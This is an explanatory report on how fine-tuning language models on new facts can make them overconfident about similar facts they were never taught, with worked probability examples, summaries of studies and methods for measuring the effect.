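# How fine-tuning on new facts can make a language model overconfident about similar facts it has never seen

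## What can go wrong when a model is taught new facts?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires facts from the huge body of text on which its developers first train it, so it has no facts about later events or private records. Developers often add such facts by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model usually learns the new facts, but fine-tuning can also change its answers about similar people, places or events that the examples never mentioned. Where it used to reply that it had no information, it may now give a definite answer that nothing in its training supports.

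Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report several such answers in *Don't Make It Up*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on questions and answers about contracts between invented companies. Then they asked it for the delivery address in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, two invented companies whose contract was not in the fine-tuning data. The base model (the model before this fine-tuning) had replied that the contract was not public and had asked for more details. The fine-tuned model replied "953 Aupudl Street". When asked for the length of the warranty in years, it replied "5". Fine-tuning had taught the model what an address in these contracts looks like (another one reads "941 Tncnje Way"), and the model produced one for a contract it had no data on.

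Fine-tuning on the contracts also changed the model's answers on an unrelated subject. Shen and colleagues asked when Jaime Vasquez, an invented author from a different dataset, recognised his inclination towards writing. The base model replied that it could find no information on a person of that name. After fine-tuning on the contracts, one version replied "16" and another "1983". An age and a year both fit a question that begins with "when", but nothing supports either answer. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what the fault looks like but not how common it is.

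### Probabilities, weights and doubt

A language model does not look answers up. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

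P(answer | question) = P(first token | question) × P(second token | question, first token) × …

If a model assigns probability 0.5 to the first half of a place name, and 0.9 to the second half given the first, it assigns 0.45 to the whole name.

The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of each answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the answers in the examples become more probable. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, −log P(answer | question), and adjusts the weights to lower it. An answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so the loss has to fall much further for a new fact than for a familiar one. The loss covers only the questions in the examples, but the same weights also produce the model's answers to other questions.

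Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a very common method that needs fewer computing resources. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes it as training a small set of new weights on top of a frozen model. LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. If W has d rows and d columns, B is d by r and A is r by d, with r small. Shen and colleagues set r to 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of almost 17 million. LoRA can still make a model less cautious, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because the answers come from W + BA. The answer "1983" about Jaime Vasquez came from the LoRA version of the model.

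A model's doubt can show in several places. One is the spread of its probabilities. For the birth year of a stranger, a model might give forty different years a few per cent each, whereas for a famous person it puts nearly everything on one year. Another is a stated confidence, which a user gets by asking for it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, put to the model the question whether it can answer correctly, and read off

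J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

which runs from 0 (it cannot) to 1 (it can). Researchers also train small classifiers, or probes, to read the same information from the model's internal activity. And then there is abstention, where the model replies that it does not know instead of giving an answer. Abstention is mostly the work of developers, who train it into a model before release. A model fresh from its first training simply continues the text.

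These signs can disagree. When the fine-tuned model gives the warranty as "5", it may have assigned that answer a probability of 0.9, or it may have assigned it 0.15 and spread the rest over other small numbers. In the second case the probabilities still show doubt, but the reader sees the same "5". Strictly speaking, a model is overconfident if the average probability it gives its answers is higher than the share of them that is correct. A model that answers a hundred questions with an average probability of 0.7 and gets ten right is badly overconfident. The replies about the contracts show lost abstention, which makes overconfidence likely but does not establish it without the probabilities.

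### Recall, forgetting and spillover

Fine-tuning on new facts can have three results, and much of the literature fails to distinguish two of them. The first is that the model recalls the taught facts, meaning the facts in the fine-tuning data that were new to it. This is the intended result, and fine-tuning generally achieves it. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning raised the score for reproducing the training answers to 1.000, the maximum.

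Forgetting is a well-known side effect of fine-tuning. For example, a model that gave the right capital for a country might give the wrong one after being fine-tuned on unrelated facts.

The delivery address in the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd is an untaught neighbour, meaning a fact of the same kind as the taught ones that the base model did not know and the fine-tuning data did not contain. The model cannot forget this fact because it never knew it, but fine-tuning changes how the model responds when asked about it. In this report, spillover means a change in the model's answers about untaught neighbours caused by learning the taught facts. Overconfidence is the harmful form of spillover.

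The distinction between forgetting and spillover matters for measurement because counting right and wrong answers detects forgetting but misses nearly all spillover. An abstention and an invented address both score zero. A developer could therefore confirm that the model has learned the taught facts and kept its general ability, and still release a model that makes up contracts.

Fu and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Accuracy on the trained questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, and scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by about three points each. On quiz questions left out of the training, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6%, and the model's ratings of its own ability to answer became almost useless. Before fine-tuning, a question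 it answered correctly had a 69% chance of receiving a higher self-rating than one it answered wrongly. Afterwards the chance was 52%, close to the 50% expected from random ratings. The experiment doesn't cleanly measure spillover, because the left-out questions mix facts that the base model knew with facts that it did not, and the fall in accuracy must be largely forgetting.

Fine-tuning can also make a model underconfident. Fu and colleagues compared seven models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that fine-tuning on facts raised accuracy in all seven, but made the models' ratings of their own ability to answer less informative in six. After fine-tuning, some models more often rated themselves unable to answer questions that they would have got right. The larger Qwen models instead became more likely to claim an ability they lacked.

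### From a conjecture to direct tests

Training a model to output facts that have no basis in what it already knows may teach it to make unfounded claims in general. If so, the damage should be most visible where the model knows nothing. Leo Gao raised this concern in a 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, before there was evidence for it, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who took it up in 2023.

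Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the first large controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before training, they sampled the model's answers many times to sort the questions into those it knew and those it didn't. They then kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share that was unknown, from none to all.

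The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with the known ones. At the point in training where it did best on fresh questions, it had mastered most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown. Up to then the unknown examples were close to harmless: removing them from the data made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training, as the model mastered them too. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relation in a linear formula,

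accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples),

with accuracy in per cent, and it accounts for 86% of the variation across their runs. In a dataset that is half known and half unknown, learning every known example adds about 3.7 points, and learning every unknown one then takes away about 4.2. The pattern also appeared, with smaller coefficients, on kinds of question that were missing from the training data altogether. Learning where one place is could thus lead to errors about who founded some company.

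In the runs with only unknown examples, the model forgot much of what it had known. Its accuracy on facts that the base model had known firmly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training, after fifty passes through the data. Over the same period, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 3.2% on test questions that the base model could not answer, which are in effect similar facts it was never taught. The model was almost always wrong about these at both points, and the experiment did not measure whether it had become more sure of its wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues set out to study the effect on "pre-existing knowledge", and their result leaves the conjecture about unfamiliar questions mostly untested.

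Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model trained on the new facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy held steady. They use "hallucination" in the same narrower sense as the earlier work, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, rather than any fluent, false statement. By that definition, "953 Aupudl Street" is not a hallucination, and a remedy that removed every hallucination could fail to prevent it.

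Direct evidence about similar facts that a model was never taught began to appear in 2025. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) briefly noted that models fine-tuned with LoRA expressed less uncertainty and sometimes favoured over-represented answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and measured the probabilities they gave to the birthplaces, employers and other details of people outside the training set. The models gave high probability to wrong details, starting at the same stage of training when they learned facts about individuals. This is overconfidence in the strict sense, but Zucchet and colleagues measured it while training models from scratch, and their fine-tuning experiments tracked forgetting. Shen and colleagues then tested whether models still abstained after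 fine-tuning, and later that year *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) described the same shift from expressing uncertainty to making up plausible answers.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a related loss in models trained on confident documents about things that do not exist. These models became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, while their confidence that real things are real stayed high. Most experiments in this field use open models with at most about 8 billion weights, so applying their results to the much larger commercial systems is an extrapolation.

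This problem can affect anyone who adds facts to a model by fine-tuning. They may want the model to cover events after its first training ended. The base model in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, for example, had no information about Rosen Zhelyazkov becoming prime minister of Bulgaria on 16 January 2025. They may also be adding company records or a law firm's case files. In each of these uses, the fine-tuning data leave out cases of the same kind as those they include, such as an appointment made a month later, a supplier who signed last week or a case still open, and users will ask about those too. A lawyer who has received twenty correct answers about closed cases has little reason to doubt the twenty-first, which is in the same format but concerns a case the model has never seen.

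## How sure should a model be about a fact it was never taught?

The lawyer's twenty-first case may well resemble the twenty closed ones. If eighteen of those settled out of court, the new one will probably settle too, so a model fine-tuned on them should give a settlement more probability than the base model did. Spillover is a fault only when the model's probabilities shift more than the taught facts justify. How large a shift they justify depends on how the untaught fact is related to them.

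### Consequences, patterns and arbitrary facts

A model can rightly be confident about a fact it was never taught if that fact follows from ones it was taught. The invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a study of how models store knowledge, include a "company city", which depends on where the person's employer has its headquarters. A model that has learned the employer, and knows where that company is based, can work out the city without a training example that states it. If the model gives the employer a probability of 0.9, and the headquarters a probability of 0.95 given that employer, it should give the city a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

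The chain of inference can be longer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on artificial documents containing false facts, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then asked for estimates that depend only indirectly on the fact, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights used the false temperature in its reasoning. A model that accepts the false temperature should revise the budget too.

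Other facts only share a pattern with the taught ones. Notice periods in tenancy law tend to be round numbers of days, so a model that has learned thirty such periods has reason to favour 30 days over 37 for the next statute. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) used 37 and 53 days as false values in one test because no real jurisdiction has them. The contracts between invented companies also have a pattern. After fine-tuning, the model was right to expect a delivery address to look like "953 Aupudl Street", but it had no reason to prefer that address to the thousands of others with the same form.

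A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact. *Physics of Language Models* gives each of 100,000 invented people a birth date picked at random from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates. A model could learn all 100,000 people's dates and still have no information about the next person's, so it should give each possible date a probability of 1/67,200. Similarly, one of the invented people in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, James Frida Zhu, comes from Shanghai and studied statistics in Rotterdam, but nobody could infer from those facts that Zhu lives in Cairo.

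Few real facts are as arbitrary as these. For example, a surname gives some clue to a birthplace, and a supplier's customers cluster near its warehouse. The arbitrary case is still the useful place to start, because the right level of confidence has an exact value in that case.

### The no-knowledge baseline

Suppose that a share pᵢ of the population has answer i, and that the question gives no clue to which answer applies to the individual. If the model gives answer i the probability qᵢ, its average loss is

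−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The sum −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the answer distribution. It is zero if everyone has the same answer and largest if all answers are equally common. The remaining term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The model cannot change the entropy, so it does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share, which makes the KL divergence zero.

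The entropy is therefore the no-knowledge baseline, the lowest expected loss a model can reach when it has learned how common each answer is but nothing about the individual. For the random birth dates it is log 67,200, or about 11.1. Assigning different probabilities to different names cannot lower the expected loss, because the names carry no information about the dates and any departure from the true shares raises it. Zucchet and colleagues measure their models' knowledge with the same kind of loss, computed over the words that state a person's details.

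A model can do worse than the baseline by being too unsure as well as by being too sure. If 60% of a company's staff live in Paris and the model spreads its probability evenly over ten cities, its loss is too high because it hasn't learned how common Paris is, which fine-tuning should correct.

### Twenty employees and ten cities

Suppose a company's employees live in ten cities. Before fine-tuning, the model has no information favoring any city, so it gives Paris a probability of 0.10 for each employee. Fine-tuning then teaches it where 20 employees live, with 12 in Paris and one in each of eight other cities. What probability should it now give Paris for an employee it was never taught about?

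The share among the taught employees is 12/20, or 0.60, but twenty people are a small sample, and the true share could easily be lower or higher. A standard way to allow for this is to begin with one imaginary resident in each city and add the real ones:

P(Paris) = (12 + 1) / (20 + 10) = 13/30 ≈ 0.43.

Each city with one taught resident gets 2/30, and the city with none gets 1/30. The imaginary residents are the prior, the belief held before seeing any data. Adding one per city treats every possible division of the staff among the ten cities as equally likely.

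The choice of prior is debatable, and it changes the answer. Starting each city with a tenth of a resident gives 12.1/21, or about 0.58, while starting each with ten residents gives 22/120, or about 0.18. But any prior of this kind gives a weighted average of the prior's 0.10 and the sample's 0.60, so the answer must lie between them and cannot be 0.95. If 95% of the staff lived in Paris, a random sample of twenty would include twelve or fewer Parisians less than three times in a million.

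More training does not justify 0.95 either. With 2,000 taught employees, 1,200 of them in Paris, the probability rises to just under 0.60 and levels off there. Repeated passes over the same twenty people add no evidence. Even if we wrongly counted fifty passes as a thousand different people, the probability would be only 601/1,010, or about 0.60.

The table compares five ways of answering questions about new employees, assuming that 60% of the whole staff live in Paris and the rest are split evenly among the other nine cities.

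| Probabilities given for a new employee | Average loss |
|---|---|
| True shares: 0.60 for Paris, 0.044 for each other city (the no-knowledge baseline) | 1.55 |
| Estimated from the 20 taught employees: 0.43 for Paris | 1.62 |
| 0.95 for Paris, the rest spread evenly | 2.11 |
| 0.10 for each city, as before fine-tuning | 2.30 |
| 0.95 for one city, which varies from name to name in proportion to how common the cities are | 3.25 |

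The model that gives Paris a probability of 0.95 is badly overconfident, since it is right only 60% of the time. Yet its loss is lower than before fine-tuning, because Paris is the most likely answer and the model now favours it. A developer who compared only the losses would conclude that the model had improved. The model that picks a separate city for each name does much worse than one that learned nothing. Its error is closer to that of the model that invented contract addresses.

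Even ideal probabilities do not guarantee a good reply. The reader sees the same answer, "Paris", whether the model gave it a probability of 0.43 or 0.95, unless the model also reports its uncertainty or abstains.

All of this assumes that the new employee comes from the same population as the taught ones. If the twenty taught employees all work at head office and the new one works at a branch in Lyon, the twelve Parisians are weak evidence about where the new one lives. If there is an even chance that the new employee belongs to an unrelated group, for which 0.10 is still the best estimate, the probability for Paris should be halfway between 0.43 and 0.10, or about 0.27.

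Fine-tuning data are seldom a random sample of the cases that users will ask about. In the lawyer's example, a case may still be open because the parties could not agree, which would make the eighteen settlements weaker evidence about it than they seem. The model usually has no record of how its examples were selected, so the developer can better judge whether they are representative.

### Evidence of better guesses

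Whether fine-tuning improves a model's guesses about untaught facts is partly an empirical question, and three studies from 2026 bear on it.

Heimann and Jacob took values such as notice periods, sums of money and percentages from American housing statutes. They checked whether the model ranked each true value above six false values of the same kind, and kept only the values on which the base model failed against two different sets of false values. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, that left 246 of 1,138 values. They then fine-tuned the model on the values from about three quarters of the statutes and tested it on both those values and the values from the remaining quarter.

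The number of correct choices also rose on the untaught statutes. Heimann and Jacob call this rise "generic correction" and subtract it from the score on the taught statutes, since it reflects better guessing rather than knowledge of a particular statute. Part of the rise would probably occur without any useful learning. The base model starts at zero only because of how they selected the values, and ranking seven values at random would put the true one first about 14% of the time, so almost any change to the model's probabilities could raise the score.

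Their yes-or-no questions avoid this problem. One is whether the law requires a corporate landlord to have an attorney, which varies by jurisdiction. They fine-tuned on 25 jurisdictions and tested on 23 others. The score is the chance that the model gives "yes" a higher probability in a jurisdiction where it is correct than in one where it is not, so a model with no knowledge of individual jurisdictions scores 0.5.

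Qwen's score on the untaught jurisdictions rose from 0.541 to 0.576 with ordinary fine-tuning, though repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.021. It rose to 0.603 with Heimann and Jacob's method, which gives the short answer in each example as much weight in the loss as the long citation next to it. The same method raised its score on the taught jurisdictions from 0.560 to 0.760. The model therefore learned mostly about the jurisdictions in its training data. It also learned a little about the others, presumably because states with similar laws on one point tend to have similar laws on another.

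Fine-tuning also caused some forgetting. Heimann and Jacob tested Qwen on 750 further values that it had ranked correctly before fine-tuning, and it then got some of them wrong. The balanced method corrected more values than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it also caused more forgetting, with 1.73 extra values corrected for each extra value forgotten. The tests rank answers against one another, so they don't show whether the model also became too sure of its wrong guesses about statutes it was never taught.

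Arbitrary facts ought to leave much less room for improvement. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied facts that are nearly arbitrary, the numerical identifiers of biological terms in the Gene Ontology ("mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 terms and their identifiers and withheld another 400. The base model already gave the correct identifier for 21 of the withheld terms. Over twenty passes through the training data, the model gave the correct identifier at least once for 22 of the other 379 (5.8%), and a term counted even if the model later got it wrong.

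Luck cannot explain 22 correct identifiers in a catalogue of 39,354 terms. Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled the base model's answer to each term fifty times. At least one answer was right for 40 of the withheld terms, and most of the gains came from these 40. After adjusting for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the literature, these terms were about fourteen times as likely as the others to become correct at any given point in training (95% confidence interval about 4 to 43). Gains among the other 338 terms were negligible.

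Fine-tuning thus brought out associations that the base model already held weakly. Where the base model had no trace of a term's identifier, training on other terms barely helped, as expected for an arbitrary fact. For those terms, a model should learn from fine-tuning what an identifier looks like but remain unsure of the digits. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded only whether answers were correct, so their results cannot show whether the model remained unsure. They did find that the model forgot some identifiers. Of the 43 terms that the base model had right, 24 became wrong at some point, and the risk was much higher for withheld terms than for those in the training data.

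A model has more basis for guessing about news, because events are connected. A model trained on who was prime minister in June can make a good guess for July. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues used continued pretraining, which resumes the first stage of training on more text instead of using a small set of questions and answers. They trained six open models, with about 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after the models' original data ended. Only about 30–40% of the pages had addresses new to the collection; the rest were fresh copies of pages already collected, which may or may not have changed. They then wrote true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from pages published after the newest training text, so none of the source articles could have been in the training data.

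Five of the six models improved on these questions. The average gain was 0.028 in macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that weights all possible answers equally, so a model cannot do well by always answering "true". OLMo2-7B improved the most, from 0.463 to 0.522, while Llama-3.1-8B fell by 0.007. When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, scores on their main news test changed by up to 0.015, so the smallest gain, 0.017, could be noise, though the larger gains are less likely to be.

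Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge and reasoning that fit the new period better, but some of the improvement may come from a better balance between "true" and "false" answers. On the true-or-false questions about recent events in their main test, Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while its accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. Learning how common each answer is helps by bringing a model closer to the no-knowledge baseline, but it doesn't teach the model about the events.

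Across all runs on the main test, about six correct answers became wrong for every ten wrong answers that became correct. For events before the original cut-off, these losses are mostly forgetting. For later events, many of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. The format required an answer to every question, and the scores do not include the models' confidence, so this study too measures improvement in guessing rather than calibration.

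### The cost of freezing beliefs

One could prevent overconfidence by keeping the model's probabilities the same as the base model's for similar facts it was not taught. Anchoring encourages this by penalising a model during training for moving away from its earlier probabilities. Keeping them fixed does no harm for a stranger's birthday if the base model already had the right range of dates. For the ten cities, it would keep the probability of Paris at 0.10 and the average loss at 2.30, although twenty examples are enough to reduce that loss to 1.62.

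The harm is greater for facts that follow from taught ones, because the model would then treat a fact as true but its consequences as false. Slocum and colleagues found a similar problem with mechanistic editing, which implants a fact by changing a model's weights in a few selected places. The edited models largely failed to use the new fact in their estimates, whereas models fine-tuned on documents did.

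A mild penalty need not noticeably lower a model's score on untaught facts. When Heimann and Jacob added one to ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen's score on untaught jurisdictions was 0.566 instead of 0.576, a difference well within the variation between runs, and Llama 3.1-8B's was unchanged at 0.595. But ordinary fine-tuning had improved those scores only slightly, so there was little improvement for the penalty to undo. When the taught facts are stronger evidence about similar untaught ones, the base model's probabilities are the wrong target. For the employee data, a remedy should lower the probability of Paris from 0.95 to about 0.43, but no further.

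## How is overconfidence about untaught facts measured?

Researchers measure this overconfidence by asking a model questions whose answers it has had no chance to learn. For example, they can check whether it gives Paris a probability of 0.43 or 0.95 when asked about a new employee.

1. Choose a population of facts of one kind, such as the home cities of a company's employees.
2. Check that the base model knows none of them.
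3. Divide the employees at random into two groups.
4. Fine-tune the model on the facts about one group only.
5. Ask the same questions about both groups, in the same words, before and after fine-tuning.

Seen probes are test questions about employees the model was taught about, and unseen probes are test questions about employees it wasn't. Spillover is the change in the model's answers to unseen probes after training. Seen probes are used to check whether the training worked, because unchanged answers to the unseen probes could otherwise mean that the model had not yet learned much.

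The seen and unseen groups must be split by individual, not by sentence. Zucchet and colleagues used 25 sentence patterns for each kind of detail, such as birthplace, in their invented biographies. For each person, they put 20 patterns in the training data and kept 5 for testing. A model that completes one of those 5 correctly has learned the fact and not just the wording, but the fact was still in the training data, so the test sentence is a seen probe. For unseen probes, they used people who appeared nowhere in the training data.

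Gekhman and colleagues also removed every training question that shared a subject or an answer with the test set. For example, questions about Bruce Smith's occupation and birthplace shared a subject. Removing shared subjects is useful in a test of spillover too, because it stops facts from leaking between the taught and untaught groups, but removing shared answers would distort the test. If nobody in the untaught group lived in Paris, a model that had correctly learned to give Paris a probability of 0.43 would be wrong whenever it answered Paris, so it would look overconfident.

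### Sorting known facts from unknown ones

Step 2 is difficult for real facts, because a model may answer correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another. Gekhman and colleagues therefore prompt the model repeatedly, using a method they call SLiCK (sampling-based categorization of knowledge). For each question they build ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind of question. From each prompt they take one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 more by drawing tokens at random, favouring the probable ones. They use the resulting 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories. The last column gives each category's share of the questions in their data.

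| Category | The 10 most-probable-token answers | The 160 random answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, the location of a place called Benedict counts as unknown. The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model's attempts included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

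Kaplan and colleagues use only the "highly known" and "unknown" categories, and they test for forgetting only on highly known facts. A test of spillover must use unknown facts instead.

SLiCK sometimes labels a known fact as unknown because it counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the reference, and 4 were more or less specific than it. SLiCK can also miss weak knowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each of 160 independent random draws, it will get all of them wrong about one time in five. Still, the label is fairly reliable in their data, since the models answered very few of the test questions labeled unknown correctly, even after fine-tuning.

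SLiCK can also make the opposite error, counting unknown facts as known, when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about where an employee lives and guesses evenly among ten cities. The chance that 160 random guesses all miss the right city is 0.9¹⁶⁰, or about 5 in 100 million. SLiCK would therefore count almost every employee's city as at least weakly known. In such cases, it is better to check whether the model gives the right city more probability, on average, than that city's share of the population.

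### Invented authors, contracts and events

Inventing the facts avoids most of these difficulties, since no base model can know the birthplace of a person who does not exist. Two widely used datasets of this kind are TOFU, which has questions and answers about invented authors such as Jaime Vasquez, and PISTOL, which has questions and answers about contracts between invented companies, such as the one between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd. Researchers built both to study unlearning, the removal of chosen facts from a model, but an experimenter can also train a model on the facts about some authors or contracts and withhold the rest.

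A model can sometimes guess an invented fact it was never taught. The name Jaime Vasquez suggests a Spanish-speaking country, so favouring such a birthplace is not overconfidence. The company name Kbyymf SA is made of random letters that give no clue to its address. However, if the company signs two contracts and only one is in the training data, the model may learn the address from that contract and so know it for the untaught one.

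A third dataset shows how much guessing and leakage can matter. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to invent events, write about each in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and then write questions about the documents. To remove guessable questions, they asked GPT-4o each one with and without the document, and tested other models only on those it could not answer without the document. The dataset can be split in several ways. One split withholds some documents about every event, and another withholds all documents in one style. Both leave every event in the training data, so neither provides the unseen probes needed here. Another split withholds a third of the events entirely.

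Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about the other two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the taught events and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the withheld ones. Training on the web text alone produced no such gain, so the invented documents must have caused it. But very little of the gain depended on whether the model had read about the event it was asked about.

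Part of the explanation is that test-takers can eliminate some of the wrong options. For example, the options for who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, one of the withheld events, were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of all the questions, and the untrained model often preferred it. Of the 183 withheld questions that the model got right only after training, it had initially chosen that option on 54. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended.

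An experimenter who measures only the model's confidence on the withheld events could mistake a justified rise for overconfidence. They also have to measure its accuracy on those events to see how much of the rise is justified.

### Near and distant probes

Unseen probes can resemble the taught facts closely or hardly at all. Suppose a model is trained on the statement that Clara Lindqvist, an invented employee, lives in Paris. The table gives five kinds of unseen probe, from most to least similar to this statement.

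| Kind of probe | Example | What a new, confident answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation, similar name | Where does Clara Lindgren live? | The model may be confusing her with Clara Lindqvist |
| Same relation, dissimilar name | Where does Tomasz Bello live? | The model now names a city for any employee |
| Another domain | Who designed the Orvane Bridge? (an invented bridge) | The model answers factual questions more readily in general |
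| Event after the training cutoff | Who won an election held last month? | The model disregards the date at which its data end |
| No answer exists | Who was king of the United States in 1950? | The model accepts a false premise |

Comparing neighbouring rows separates the causes. If confidence rises more for Clara Lindgren than for Tomasz Bello, the similar name caused the difference. An unusual number of "Paris" answers about her would confirm this. If confidence rises for Bello but not for the bridge, the model has learned to answer the kind of question asked about Bello more readily.

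The last two rows need care. Some later events are predictable, such as when a popular prime minister stands for re-election, so a degree of confidence can be justified. Questions with no answer are easy to score because every definite reply is wrong, but rejecting a false premise is a different skill from recognising a lack of information about an ordinary employee.

Distant probes, such as a question about the king of the United States, cannot show whether spillover has affected facts similar to those taught. Fine-tuning on home cities makes city names more probable after questions about where someone lives. This may happen for every employee in the company without changing the reply about the king. A developer who tested only the question about the king would then find no spillover, even though the model was making up home cities. Distant probes are useful for measuring how far an effect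 reaches once near probes have detected it.

Two kinds of question can be more closely related than they seem. Gekhman and colleagues set aside 12 kinds of question to test how far the effect of training spread, but dropped five because they were too close to the kinds in the training data. Where a person died, for instance, may be related to where they were born. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also grades its tests by their distance from the new facts, with questions of the same type, questions of other types and questions from outside the dataset. But it reports falls in accuracy, so its tests measure how far forgetting spreads rather than overconfidence.

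### Turning answers into numbers

Suppose the untaught employees are spread evenly across ten cities, and their names carry no information about which city they live in. After fine-tuning, a model assigns a probability of 0.91 to one city and 0.01 to each of the other nine, and the favoured city varies from name to name. The table compares this model with one that assigns 0.10 to each city, which is ideal when nothing is known about the individual. Entropy and loss are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

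| Measure | 0.10 on each city | 0.91 on one city, 0.01 on each other |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entropy of the model's answers | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Expected loss | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Excess over the no-knowledge baseline | 0 | 1.85 |

The second model's entropy is −0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.50. Its favoured city is right one time in ten, so its expected loss is −0.1 log 0.91 − 0.9 log 0.01 = 4.15. Both models have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't show which one is overconfident.

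**Top probability and entropy.** The top probability is the probability the model gives its most likely answer, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Neither measures whether the answers are right. A top probability of 0.91 is overconfident for an arbitrary untaught fact but may be justified for one that follows from taught facts.

Both are also harder to compute for free text than for ten cities, because the same answer can take many forms. Researchers often average the model's confidence over the tokens of a reply instead, but predictable tokens can inflate this average. In "953 Aupudl Street", a model that has learned the format will give "Street" a probability close to 1, which raises the average even if the model's confidence in the number and the name hasn't increased.

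When a model's probabilities are not available, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. However, agreement under one prompt is a poor guide to what the model will answer under another. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The experiment does not measure spillover, because the model already knew these facts.

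**Calibration error.** This measure compares confidence with accuracy. The usual version sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.9 to 1.0, and computes

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|.

For the second model in the table, it is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. The absolute value doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a study of overconfidence should also report the signed difference.

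Mixing seen and unseen probes hides much of the overconfidence on the unseen ones. For example, a model might answer 100 seen probes with confidence 0.99 and get them all right, and answer 100 unseen probes with confidence 0.91 and get ten right. All 200 answers fall into the same confidence bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.55. The calibration error is 0.40, about half of the 0.81 for the unseen probes alone.

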